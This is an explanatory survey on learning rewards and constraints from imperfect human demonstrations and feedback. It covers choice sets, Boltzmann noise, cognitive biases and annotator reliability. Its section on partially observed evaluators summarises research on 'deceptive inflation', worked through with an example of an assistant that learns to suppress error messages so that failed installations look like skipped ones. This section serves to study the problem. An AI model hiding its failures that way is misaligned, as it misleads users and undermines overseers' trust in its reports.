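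The learner first uses the demonstrations to model how the environment responds near them. It then searches for small changes to each demonstration that would have earned more reward. An expert would have made such a change if free to do so, so the method treats the improved version as infeasible. It also applies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a standard test for a constrained optimum, where some constraint must be active wherever the reward could still increase. Zhang and colleagues report that the method recovered constraints better in simulated control tasks than earlier methods that learn from a fixed data set.

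This inference depends on the demonstrator being good at the task. If a person misses an improvement, the method will classify it as infeasible. That is correct if the person never noticed the improvement and the goal is to recover their choice set, but wrong if they knew about it and made a mistake.

### When a constraint differs from a large penalty

A learner could give the lower bridge a large negative reward instead of inferring a constraint. This may work just as well in a single environment. Liu and colleagues use a small example to show how the two explanations lead to different predictions in a new environment.

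A demonstrator can reach a goal by two routes. The shorter one passes through a particular state and earns 10, and the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the longer route. One learner infers that the state is off limits, while another infers that it carries a penalty of 1 + η, where η is any positive number. If η is 0.5, the second learner values the shorter route at 8.5, so both learners take the longer route, as the demonstrator did.

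Now the reward changes so that the longer route earns only 9 − 2η, or 8, while the shorter one still earns 10 before the penalty. The first learner keeps to the longer route because it has no other option. The second takes the shorter route, which earns 8.5 after the penalty, and so goes through the state that the demonstrator always avoided. The transitions between states are the same in both environments, but Liu and colleagues point out that changing them can also alter the effect of a penalty.

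More demonstrations in the first environment would narrow this gap but not close it. Suppose the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with β = 5. With a penalty of 1.5, they would take the shorter route 7.6% of the time, so the chance of never seeing it in 20 demonstrations is 21%. That chance rises to 87% with a penalty of 2, and to 100% with a strict constraint, which is the limiting case of an infinite penalty. We can therefore infer from the data that the penalty is probably not small, but we can't put an upper limit on it.

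Inferring a hard constraint isn't always safer than inferring a large penalty. A driver who never crosses a solid white line in a year of recordings may still cross it to avoid hitting a child. A learner that treats the line as a hard constraint would wrongly rule this out, while one that uses a large finite penalty could allow it. Telling which is correct requires observing the person when the forbidden option is worth much more than usual.

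### When the reward is unknown too

So far the learner has known the reward, so it could infer constraints from cases where the person could seemingly have done better. A learner that has to infer both the reward and the constraints can't do this. Rewards are already ambiguous without constraints, and Liu and colleagues note that inferring the two together makes the ambiguity substantially worse.

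In the coffee example, compare "upright" with "three-quarters", now defined so that reward falls in proportion to the distance from a 75% spill. Under both rewards, a 75% spill is worth a quarter of a unit more than a 100% spill. If the person can only choose between those two, both rewards predict a 75% spill 77.7% of the time and a 100% spill 22.3% of the time, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. But the two rewards rank the options the person lacked differently, so a robot that can choose any option would keep the cup level under one reward and spill three quarters of the coffee under the other.

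A learner can learn more by observing the same person or constraint in more than one situation. Suppose the person also uses the joystick to carry a glass of water, and says they want it level. If they still spill at least 75%, the joystick is probably the problem, and the learner can use the short list of options when it interprets the coffee demonstrations. If they carry the water without spilling any, they have more control than that, and the 7.6% probability of "upright" looks reasonable after all. The learner has to assume that the limits are the same in both tasks, which would be false if, for example, the coffee cup were heavier.

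Liu and colleagues describe two multi-task methods that differ in what the learner knows about the rewards. In one, by Kim and colleagues (2023), the learner knows the reward for every task and searches for a single constraint that explains all the demonstrations. Using several tasks helps because a constraint that overfits one will often contradict the behaviour in another. Kim and colleagues also limit the search to a set of plausible constraints chosen in advance.

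Lindner and colleagues (2024) infer constraints without knowing the reward. They summarise each demonstrated policy by its expected features, such as the average amount of coffee spilled, and assume that the constraint limits a weighted sum of those features. If several policies are safe, any random mixture of them must also be safe, because its weighted sum is an average of theirs. The learner treats all other policies as unsafe. This is cautious, but a robot taught by people who spilled 75% and 100% of their coffee could choose any average in that range and nothing lower.

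*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers both rewards and constraints from demonstrations by people with different tastes. The learner is given the features that might matter and assumes that everyone faces the same constraints. It repeatedly sorts the trajectories into groups, fits a reward to each group, and adds constraints that make the full set of demonstrations more likely.

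One test of this method used a 6-by-6 grid of grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. The learner received ten trajectories from a simulated agent that liked grass and ten from one that liked rocks, without labels identifying which agent produced each. Neither agent could enter the water, and the learner marked it as forbidden. The learner also marked some ordinary squares that neither agent had happened to visit.

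Having two kinds of demonstrator helps because a square that only the grass-lover avoids probably reflects its preferences, while one that both avoid is more likely to be off limits. However, water is also a feature in the reward, so a strong enough dislike of it would keep both agents out even if entering it were allowed. The experiment shows that the method can recover a shared constraint when there is one, but not that it can distinguish such a constraint from a shared dislike.

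### What a confidence level promises

Most of these methods return a single set of constraints. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 70%. The method is meant to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. It assumes that the reward is known and that the demonstrators never make mistakes.

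The learner estimates how acceptable each trajectory is on a scale from 0 to 1, which can be read as the fraction of people who would judge it safe. It represents uncertainty about that fraction with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. For 70% confidence, it uses the distribution's 30th percentile, because the true fraction has a 70% chance of being higher.

Suppose the learner has the equivalent of three demonstrations in favour of a trajectory and none against, which gives a Beta(4, 1) distribution. At 70% confidence the learner would use the 30th percentile, which is 0.74, and at 90% confidence it would use the 10th percentile, which is 0.56. With the equivalent of nineteen demonstrations in favour, these values rise to 0.94 and 0.89. The constraint therefore becomes stricter when more confidence is required, but the learner can relax it as it collects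 more data.

The 70% is only as accurate as the Beta distribution behind it. That distribution comes from a neural network trained to make the demonstrations likely, not to produce correct probabilities. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that the resulting policy respects the true constraint.

They tested the method on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, with 50 runs of each. At 70% confidence, the policy broke the true constraint less than 30% of the time for four of the robots. Neither this method nor any other they tried met that target for the fifth, a cart balancing a pole. On one robot, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both the violations and the reward earned. The user can also use this trade-off to decide whether to collect more demonstrations, because there are too few if the policy earns too little reward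 at the required confidence.

These results are encouraging, but the method's guarantee is about the probability that the inferred constraint is strict enough, not the violation rate. If the inferred constraint is slightly too loose, the policy might violate the true constraint on every run if the reward favours behaviour that the inferred constraint wrongly allows, or never if it doesn't.

Inferring a strict constraint is also cautious only when the robot has to obey it. When a learner uses the constraint to interpret choices, strictness can be reckless, because ruling out options the person really had leads the learner to attribute their choice to a lack of alternatives instead of to their preferences. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm has the same weakness when someone with full control of the joystick spills coffee on purpose.

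### Averaging over the sets a person might have had

Economists have studied for decades what can be learned without seeing the choice set. Manski set out the basic problem in *The Structure of Random Utility Models* (1977). If an analyst doesn't know which set C a person chose from, the probability of a choice is an average over the possible sets:

P(c | r) = Σ P(C) · P(c | r, C).

ICRL usually selects one C, whereas this formula keeps all of them and weights them by their probability. In the coffee example, suppose the person has either all five options or only the two largest spills. After a single 75% spill, the probability of "upright" depends on how likely the limitation was beforehand:

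| Prior probability that the person is limited | Posterior probability of "upright" |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 31.0% |
| 50% | 65.0% |
| 100% | 77.7% |

The learner does not know P(C), and choice frequencies from one fixed menu are too few to determine it. Five options can form 31 non-empty sets, so P(C) has 30 free parameters, not counting those of the reward, but the menu gives only four independent frequencies. With 20 options, there are more than a million possible sets and only 19 independent frequencies. The learner therefore needs either further observations or an assumption about how the sets arise.

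### Using something that changes attention

One approach uses a variable that affects which options people notice but not how much they like them. Shelf position is a plausible example. Suppose a shop sells peanuts in a flashy pack and a plain pack, and shoppers always notice the flashy one. When the plain pack is at eye level, everyone notices it too, and 60% of shoppers buy it. When it is at ankle height, 5% buy it.

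If shelf height doesn't change what people like, 60% of the shoppers who noticed the plain pack at ankle height would still have bought it. Since 5% of all shoppers bought it there, only about 8% noticed it (5% ÷ 60%).

This calculation is valid only if position has no effect on the reward and the shoppers at the two heights have the same tastes. Attention must also be complete at some position, so that the choices there reveal the preference directly. A reward learner could try to meet these requirements by randomizing the order of options on a screen, or by highlighting one of them. It would have to record what it displayed and include a condition in which the person confirmed that they had looked at everything.

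Abaluck and Adams-Prassl showed in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021) that such a variable isn't always necessary, because inattentive people respond differently to changes in different options. Suppose electricity customers either stay with their current supplier without looking around, or compare it with its only rival and take the better offer. If all customers paid full attention, only the difference in price would matter, so a £1 rise at the current supplier should move as many customers as a £1 cut at the rival.

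When attention is limited, the price rise also prompts some people to start looking. If m is the probability of looking, which depends only on the current supplier's price p₀, and q is the probability that someone who looks will switch, the rival's share is s = m · q. A small rise in p₀ changes that share by m′q + mq′, where m′ and q′ are the effects of the rise on m and q. A cut of the same size at the rival changes it by only mq′, because people who aren't looking don't see the cut. Dividing the difference between these two changes, m′q, by s gives m′/m, the proportional effect of the price rise on attention.

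For example, if the rival has 10% of customers and gains 0.6 percentage points from the price rise and 0.2 from the price cut, the difference is 0.4 points. Dividing that difference by the rival's 10% share gives 4%, which is how much a £1 rise increases the number of people who look around. To find out how many people that is, the analyst needs one more assumption, such as that everyone starts looking once the current price is high enough.

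The inference relies on two assumptions, that the probability of looking depends only on the current supplier and that people who look care only about price differences. The second could fail if customers resent a price rise more than they value an equal saving elsewhere, which would produce the same imbalance even if every customer paid attention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl also study a version without a default, in which the chance of noticing each option depends only on that option's attributes.

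When a person supervises a robot, the default is to let it carry on. A learner could measure how much more often people intervene when the robot's own trajectory gets worse, and how much more often they do so when the available correction gets better by the same amount. If worsening the robot's trajectory has the larger effect, some of the people who left the robot alone probably weren't watching. To make this comparison, the learner would need to vary the two separately and know that both changes matter equally to the person. That is hard to know when the reward is still being learned. The comparison is easier in economics, where both changes can be made in price and a pound is worth the same whichever supplier charges it.

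### Taking options off the menu

Other models use choices from several menus. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Stochastic Choice and Consumer Consideration Sets* (2014), assume that a person notices each option independently, with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the rest of the menu. The person then takes the option they noticed that is highest in a fixed ranking, or nothing if they noticed nothing.

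Suppose a shopper prefers the plain peanuts but notices them only 30% of the time, and notices the flashy pack 90% of the time.

| Menu | Buys plain | Buys flashy | Buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both packs | 30% | 63% | 7% |
| Flashy only | – | 90% | 10% |
| Plain only | 30% | – | 70% |

Comparing sales across menus shows that shoppers prefer the plain pack, even though the flashy one sells more than twice as often. Removing the plain pack raises sales of the flashy one, so some shoppers who noticed both must have been choosing the plain pack. Removing the flashy pack doesn't change sales of the plain one, because a shopper who notices the plain pack buys it whether or not the flashy one is there. To infer the ranking this way, a learner would need to see choices with each option removed and record when the person chose nothing.

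The test fails if the person makes Boltzmann errors, since removing any option then raises the probability of the others. It also fails if one option affects whether the person notices another. *A Random Attention Model* (2020), by Cattaneo and colleagues, replaces independence with the weaker assumption that removing an option can't make the person less likely to consider any particular set that didn't contain it. In this model, the person still chooses the best option they considered.

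This assumption supports a different test. If removing option b makes people choose option a less often, they must prefer a to b. If they preferred b, they would choose a only when they had failed to consider b, and by assumption removing b can't make those occasions rarer. Removing b therefore couldn't make them choose a less often.

This could happen with the peanuts if the flashy packaging drew people to the shelf. If removing the flashy pack cut sales of the plain pack from 30% to 10%, people must prefer the plain pack. If sales of the plain pack stay level or go up, the test doesn't show which pack people prefer. The weaker assumption is easier to believe but will often leave the ranking undecided.

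### Assuming only a minimum number of options

In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan and colleagues make no assumption about how people come to consider some options and not others, and they allow the choice set to depend on the person's tastes in any way. They assume only that each person chooses the best option in their set and that every set contains at least m options, where m is known.

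This rules out some rewards. If a person had at least m options, at least m − 1 of them were worse than the one they took. The choice must therefore rank no lower than n − m + 1 among the n feasible options. In the coffee example, n is 5 and the person spills 75%.

| Minimum number of options | Lowest rank the choice can have | Surviving rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5th | "Upright", "three-quarters" and "spill" |
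| 2 | 4th | "Upright", "three-quarters" and "spill" |
| 3 | 3rd | "Three-quarters" and "spill" |
| 4 | 2nd | "Three-quarters" and "spill" |
| 5 | 1st | "Three-quarters" |

If the person could manage only two spills, a minimum of two is correct and leaves all three rewards possible, but a minimum of three is wrong and eliminates "upright", which may be the true reward. The bounds protect the learner from mistakes about which options were missing, but not from overstating how many there were.

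In a population, the same logic gives limits on how common each preference can be. If everyone can choose from at least two of the five spills and 22% of people empty the cup, then at least 22% must rank some other spill below a full one, since nobody takes their worst option when they have another. Barseghyan and colleagues derive a complete set of such inequalities and keep every combination of preferences that satisfies them. This usually gives a range of answers instead of a single estimate.

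The range can still be informative. Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households' choices of car insurance deductible. They found that low risk aversion could explain the data, and that the model could account for the choices only if more than three quarters of households had limited choice sets.

Using these bounds to learn a reward requires a complete list of feasible options and a minimum that can be justified without relying on the choices being interpreted. For the joystick, the person could be asked beforehand to produce as many different spills as they can. Each spill they produce on request is an option they have, regardless of what they want done with the coffee.

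## Random and systematic error in how people act

People can choose badly even when every option is open to them and they know it. They may pick the wrong option by accident, plan only a few steps ahead, or have the facts wrong. Their choices still depend on what they want, unlike labels that reflect no preference, so a learner with an accurate model of a person's errors can learn from those errors too.

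Only some errors average out. In the coffee example, with all five spills available and β at 5, a demonstration that spills a fraction s of the cup adds 5 − 10s to the log-odds of "upright" (the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "spill"). A demonstration that spills nothing adds 5, one that spills half the cup adds 0, and one that spills 75% subtracts 2.5.

A clumsy person who wants the cup upright might have spills that average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Each demonstration then adds 1 on average to the evidence that they want it upright, with a standard deviation of 2. Over n independent demonstrations, the total averages n, with a standard deviation of only 2√n. After four demonstrations the total is 4, give or take 4, so the learner could easily be wrong, but after a hundred it is 100, give or take 20.

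Now suppose a badly mounted camera makes a tilted cup look level, so the same person spills 20 percentage points more every time. The average spill rises to 60%, each demonstration subtracts 1 on average, and the total after a hundred is −100, give or take 20. The extra demonstrations make the learner certain of the wrong reward. If the camera's effect were known, the learner could subtract the 20 points first, and the demonstrations would be as useful as before.

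### What a biased person can reveal

Researchers can't check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward, because they have no way to look it up. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people instead. They started from the Bellman update, the standard calculation for planning, which finds the action with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted next-state value, and sets the current state's value to that sum. They then changed one part of the calculation at a time to simulate eight biases.

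| Part of the calculation | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Illusion of control | Misjudges how much is down to chance |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Optimism or pessimism | Expects good (or bad) outcomes too often |
| Size of rewards | Prospect bias | Underrates large amounts, and may weigh losses more than gains |
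| Adding rewards up | Extremal bias | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Weight on the future | Myopia (two versions), hyperbolic discounting | Looks only a few steps ahead, or gives too much weight to the near future |

Chan and colleagues gave the learner the type and strength of the person's bias. The learner applied Bayes' rule exactly to the person's behaviour in 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate rewards. Its score was log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the posterior probability of the true reward. Many biases made inference worse, especially in extreme forms. But after 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias had some strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person.

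A person who makes random errors can reveal more about their reward than a rational person does. Suppose one button is worth θ, a positive whole number, and another is worth nothing. A rational person always presses the first, whatever θ is. A Boltzmann person makes fewer errors the larger θ is, so a learner that knows β can infer θ from a long enough record of choices. Without β, the learner can't distinguish a β of 2 and a θ of 1 from a β of 1 and a θ of 2, because the person presses the first button 88% of the time in both cases.

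Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator. A driver wants to move into the right lane, which has two slower cars in it, without losing speed. The learner considers four equally likely weights that the driver might put on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars at all four weights. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges there if the weight is low, but goes off the road to overtake the car in front if the weight is high enough.

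| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

The last column is e raised to minus the log loss. With seven steps, the learner ends at one in four, the same as where it started. The results for three and five steps can be explained by how many of the four weights lead to overtaking. If two do, seeing what the driver does should cut the log loss by 0.693, close to the 0.696 drop with three steps. If only one does, the expected cut is 0.562, the same as the drop with five steps.

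The driver's short-sightedness helps here only because the learner's model uses the driver's exact planning horizon. If the model used a horizon of seven steps instead, no candidate weight would explain a car leaving the road.

### The cost of assuming the wrong error

Chan and colleagues gave the learner the standard Boltzmann model, with β fixed at 10, regardless of the person's true bias. This learner did far worse than one with the correct model, and sometimes worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior.

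In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a second reward is too far away for them to take into account. The Boltzmann learner wrongly assumes they compared the two, and infers that the nearby reward can't be worth much less than the distant one.

The "worse than the prior" finding is strong evidence of overconfidence but weaker evidence about how often the learner would act badly, because log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With 64 equally likely rewards, the prior scores 4.16. A learner that gave the true reward a probability of 90% half of the time and 0.001% the other half would score 5.8, which is worse, even though it was right half of the time.

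In many cases the learner could recover much of the loss by assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. In the grid, for example, any planning horizon that reaches the nearby reward but not the distant one leads to the same inference, so the learner doesn't need to know the exact horizon. Even assuming the wrong version of myopia helped, such as steep discounting when the person actually stopped planning after a few steps. Learning more from a biased person than from a rational one is harder, and Chan and colleagues say it requires a precise model of the bias.

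### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues kept the Boltzmann model but measured β instead of assuming it. They told the person which reward to pursue, asked for feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most likely. They fitted β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about when to stop the robot, because answering a comparison is often easier than steering the robot.

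In simulated grids, the fitted β led to much lower regret than a default of 1 when the person was very noisy, and came close to the result with the true β. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. For example, suppose someone with a true β of 1 wants the cup upright and labels five pairs of recordings, each pair with a 25% and a 75% spill. They have a 62% chance of getting each label right, so there is a 6% chance that they get exactly one right. If that happens, a learner with the correct β gives "upright" a probability of 18%, while a learner that assumes a β of 5 gives it 0.06%. A learner that assumes too low a β takes longer to become confident when the labels are good.

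Even with a perfect demonstrator, assuming a low β can lead the learner to the wrong reward. Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe in this case, because the true reward fits the data best whatever β the learner assumes, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose someone's reward is minus half the fraction spilled, and they always keep the cup level. With β at 5, a level cup has probability 0.49 under that reward and 0.71 under the full "upright" reward, so they will look more like someone with the full reward. The mistake is harmless here, since a level cup is best under both rewards, but it would matter if the robot had to weigh spilled coffee against time.

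When people's errors were systematic, fitting β reduced regret for myopia and extremal bias but not for optimism, and the fitted learner often did much worse than one that knew the bias. Under strong optimism, no reward made the Boltzmann model fit the behaviour well. Even a good fit doesn't prove that the inferred reward is right. Under extreme myopia, the model fitted well, but about equally well for every reward, so the learner couldn't find the true one.

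These results look more favorable to the Boltzmann model than those of Chan and colleagues, and the treatment of β is probably the main reason. Fixing β at 10 makes every systematic error count as strong evidence about the reward, whereas a fitted β falls when the person does badly, which keeps the posterior closer to the prior.

Fitting β can also make a constraint look like random error. When told to keep the cup upright, the person who can spill only 75 or 100% of it does worse than someone choosing at random from the five options, who would spill 50% on average. The best-fitting β is therefore zero, so the learner ignores the person's demonstrations and leaves the probability of "upright" at 50%. That is better than the 7.6% it would reach with β at 5, but worse than the 77.7% it would reach with the correct choice set.

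The best type of query also depends on β. Larian and colleagues' learner gained more information from demonstrations than from comparisons when it had few queries and β was very large. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations keep this advantage only when β is high. A very noisy demonstrator, with a low β, often produces a trajectory that reveals little about the reward, whereas a well-chosen comparison limits the person to two informative options.

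In a test of this, seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately hard to use precisely. Fitting β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is very small, and the method requires people to pursue a reward that the experimenter has chosen. They may make different errors when pursuing their own.

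### Learning the bias instead of naming it

A single β can't describe systematic error. A more flexible approach is to learn the person's planner, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour, from data. Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan (2019) tried this with deep learning in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. According to Chan and colleagues, it had very limited benefit over assuming Boltzmann noise, which Shah's team attributed to the learned planner being brittle compared with exact planning.

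Even with better networks, the learner would need assumptions about how people plan. If it sees only tilted cups, it can't tell whether the person likes spilling or tilts the cups by mistake (a later section covers the proofs), so it has to get its model of the person's planning from somewhere else. It can learn that model from a task with a known reward, like the glass of water that helped to reveal a constraint, if the person errs in the same way on both tasks. It can also assume that the person is nearly optimal and depart from that assumption only as far as needed to fit the data, but this fails if the bias is large.

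Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model errors that persist over time. The ordinary Boltzmann model treats the errors in separate choices as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, so someone who errs in one direction at first will probably keep doing so.

In a simplified version, the person picks one level of spill by the Boltzmann model and then repeats it. Ten 75% spills then count as one piece of evidence, and the probability of "upright" stays at 7.6%. If the learner treated them as ten independent choices, that probability would fall to about one in 70 billion. The learner still leans toward the wrong conclusion, but further evidence could now change it. However, it also learns more slowly from people who are consistent because they know what they want.

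Abdel Sadek and colleagues list this model among methods that can improve reward inference by learning how people fall short of the best choice, and note that all of these methods assume the person's policy is fixed. More recent work on attention-aware inverse planning (2025) returned to specifying a particular bias, limited attention, and estimating its strength.

### People who are still learning

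Someone new to a joystick improves with practice, and someone new to a music service may not know which genres they like. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) showed that a person who is still learning can reveal more about their preferences than an experienced one.

In their smallest example, a person chooses between two buttons. One gives an apple and the other a banana, but the machine sometimes swaps them. If it swaps them half of the time, the buttons make no difference, and someone who knows this presses them at random. A beginner who doesn't know this and gets an apple from the first button tends to press it again if they like apples and try the other if they don't. Suppose they value a liked fruit at 1, a disliked fruit at −1 and the untried button at 0, with β at 2. They will then repeat the first button 88% of the time if they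 like apples and 12% if they don't, so seeing a single repeat raises the probability that they like apples from 50% to 88%.

In a 5-by-5 grid with 25 candidate rewards, a simulated beginner revealed more about the reward than a fixed Boltzmann demonstrator when β was 2, but less when β was 10. After 181 demonstrations, a learner that mistook a beginner for a fixed demonstrator, or the reverse, gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% it started with. The learner inferred least from the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common habit of letting people practise before recording them. If the learner allowed for improvement but misjudged how the person improved, it still did well in most cases.

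Giles and Chan simulated specific learning rules. In 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what a reward learner can guarantee without knowing the demonstrator's learning rule. Their first kind of demonstrator is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero. Many learning rules satisfy this weak assumption.

The observer can easily find this person's best action by naming whatever they did last. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the total loss from following that advice is at most 1 more than the bound on the person's own regret. But the observer can't, in general, recover the rest of the reward. Someone who keeps the cup level every time has no regret if a level cup is worth 1 and every spill is worth 0, and also none if all five outcomes are worth 0.2, because then nothing they do is a mistake. The behaviour is identical in both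 cases, so any estimate of the reward must be badly wrong in at least one of them, however long the observer watches. A robot that can always keep the cup level doesn't need to know which case is true, but one that has to choose between a 25% spill and a long delay does.

The second kind of demonstrator keeps making Boltzmann errors while their estimate of the reward converges to the truth. The observer can recover the rest of the reward from those errors by taking the logarithm of how often each option occurs and dividing it by β. If β is 5 and the person keeps the cup level 71.5% of the time and spills a quarter 20.5% of the time, the estimated difference in reward is ln(71.5/20.5)/5 = 0.25, which is the true difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this estimate shrinks towards zero if the observer knows β and every option occurs at some point.

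The proven bound is very loose because it grows as the rarest option gets rarer. Someone who wants the cup upright empties it only 0.48% of the time. After 10,000 demonstrations, the bound at 95% confidence still allows an error of about 4.5, even though the rewards span only 1. Ordinary sampling error would be closer to 0.03. The theorem therefore establishes that the estimate converges, but it is little help in deciding how much data to collect. It also requires the person to end up with a perfect estimate of the reward, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit is a poor picture of human limits.

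### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The camera in the coffee example misleads the person acting, and the same thing happens to people who judge a recording. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or suppress it.

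Suppose a skipped installation is worth 0 to the user, a failure with an error message −3, and a failure with a hidden message −4. The user sees a log with no message and thinks it 25% likely that the assistant hid a failure and 75% likely that it skipped the step. The expected value of that log is then −1, so the user prefers it to a log that shows the error, which is worth −3. A learner that assumes the user saw everything will infer that hiding a failure is better than reporting it, and an assistant trained on that reward will hide its failures. More labels won't help, because every user with the same belief will err in the same direction.

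Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the assistant wastes effort showing its work because the user is too suspicious of silence. Lang and colleagues prove that when the log depends only on what happened, and training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, the policy must show at least one of these failures.

A learner that knows the user's beliefs can do better, but may still not do well enough. In the example, it learns that 0.25h + 0.75k = −1, where h is the value of a hidden failure and k is the value of a skipped step. The true values (h = −4, k = 0) satisfy this equation, but so do h = 2 and k = −2, which would make a hidden failure the best result. Comparing the same two logs more times cannot show which pair of values is correct.

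Lang and colleagues compared ordinary preference learning with a belief-aware version on four simulated cases. The ordinary version never found the best policy, while the belief-aware version found it in three cases. It failed in the fourth because of the remaining ambiguity, and they attribute one of its successes to luck because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

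Nobody knows what probability a user gives to every possible sequence of events, and users surely don't think that way, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe beliefs in terms of a few features instead. They cite an early experiment in which evaluators watched a simulated robot hand and thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the learner knows what the evaluators believed, it can treat their approval as approval of grasping, and reward grasping.

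Lang and Forré also work out when the ambiguity disappears. Roughly, the evaluator has to see enough situations, and hold different enough beliefs about them, to separate the value of each feature. In the software example, a single log stating that the assistant skipped the step would be enough, because the user's judgement of it would give k = 0, and the equation above would then give h = −4. Their results are purely theoretical, and their proposal to build the belief model from a large AI model has not been tested.

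### Beliefs about what the agent can do

An evaluator may see everything in a recording and still be wrong about the agent that will learn from their answer. For example, driving close to a cliff is quicker, and it is a good choice for a car that never swerves. Whether an evaluator prefers it may depend on how well they think the car drives.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, ran an experiment with people recruited online. One group first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of legal drives, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015).

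The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the study doesn't show which video caused it. Only 138 of 259 participants remained after quality checks and balancing, 46 in each group, and the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. A crash may also simply make people think about safety, whatever their opinion of the car. Whatever the cause, though, people who presumably wanted much the same from a car gave different labels, and a learner that assumes the labels reflect only reward would infer different tastes.

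In a simulation in the same paper, accurate beliefs about how often an agent acted randomly usually helped it learn, but not always. The agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs, taking a random action some fraction of the time, and learned from simulated labels based on either the correct fraction or a wrong one. When half of its actions were random, its average return was −7.36 with labels based on the correct fraction and −8.45 with labels based on perfect control. When only 10% were random, the labels based on perfect control led to a higher average return, 3.11 against 1.47.

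Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling labellers about the agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour throughout training. The labels would then suit the agent's current abilities, but not necessarily its later ones. If people prefer slow driving because the car still drives badly, a learner that treats this as a preference for slowness itself will keep the car slow after its driving has improved.

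## Testing whether a preference label reflects a preference

A short-sighted driver and a misinformed evaluator both have preferences, but a paid annotator may have none between the options being compared. The annotator's label would still look the same as one from someone with a strong preference.

A single label can't show whether it reflects a real preference, but several labels may. Ghafouri and colleagues assume that a real preference should stay the same despite irrelevant changes, such as a week's delay or a new wording. They sort annotators' responses into four types.

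### Four types of response

The idea of non-attitudes, or answers with no opinion behind them, goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they had given months earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

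A constructed preference is one a person forms while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone asked a chatbot whether Kanye West is a good role model, and it declined to take a side. One annotator scored this reply twice, at 87 and at 54. Both scores are reasonable, because the reply could seem balanced or evasive. Such answers reflect something about what the person cares about, but they may not carry over to another context. In a classic example, people choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die.

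A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the labelling process. One annotator gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's words. The 47 suggests they hadn't read it properly.

Genuine preferences tend to be stable over time, stay the same when the question is reworded, fit with the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does. But a genuine preference can still be unsettled. For example, an annotator who gave scores of 63 and 85 to a chatbot's agreement with a political statement may have had mixed feelings about chatbots taking political positions.

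Designers should drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask a better question when preferences are constructed, and improve the task or use more careful annotators when answers are artifacts. Genuine preferences can go into training. Because the types need different treatment, Ghafouri and colleagues object to both random utility models and richer noise models, such as those where reliability varies by annotator or prompt. Even the richer models would treat all four types as one kind of noise. A sufficiently detailed model could tell the types apart, but only if the data included repeated or reworded items.

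### What each test detects and misses

Suppose an annotator compares two chatbot answers and later sees the same pair again. If they independently prefer the first answer with probability p each time, the probability that they agree with themselves is p² + (1 − p)². The table gives this figure for six imaginary annotators, as well as the figures for a reworded question and for a swapped order.

| Annotator | Same pair again | Question reworded | Order swapped |
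|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the first answer 92% of the time | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Same, but the new wording reverses the preference | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Always clicks on the left | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reads carefully and finds the answers equally good | 50% | 50% | 50% |
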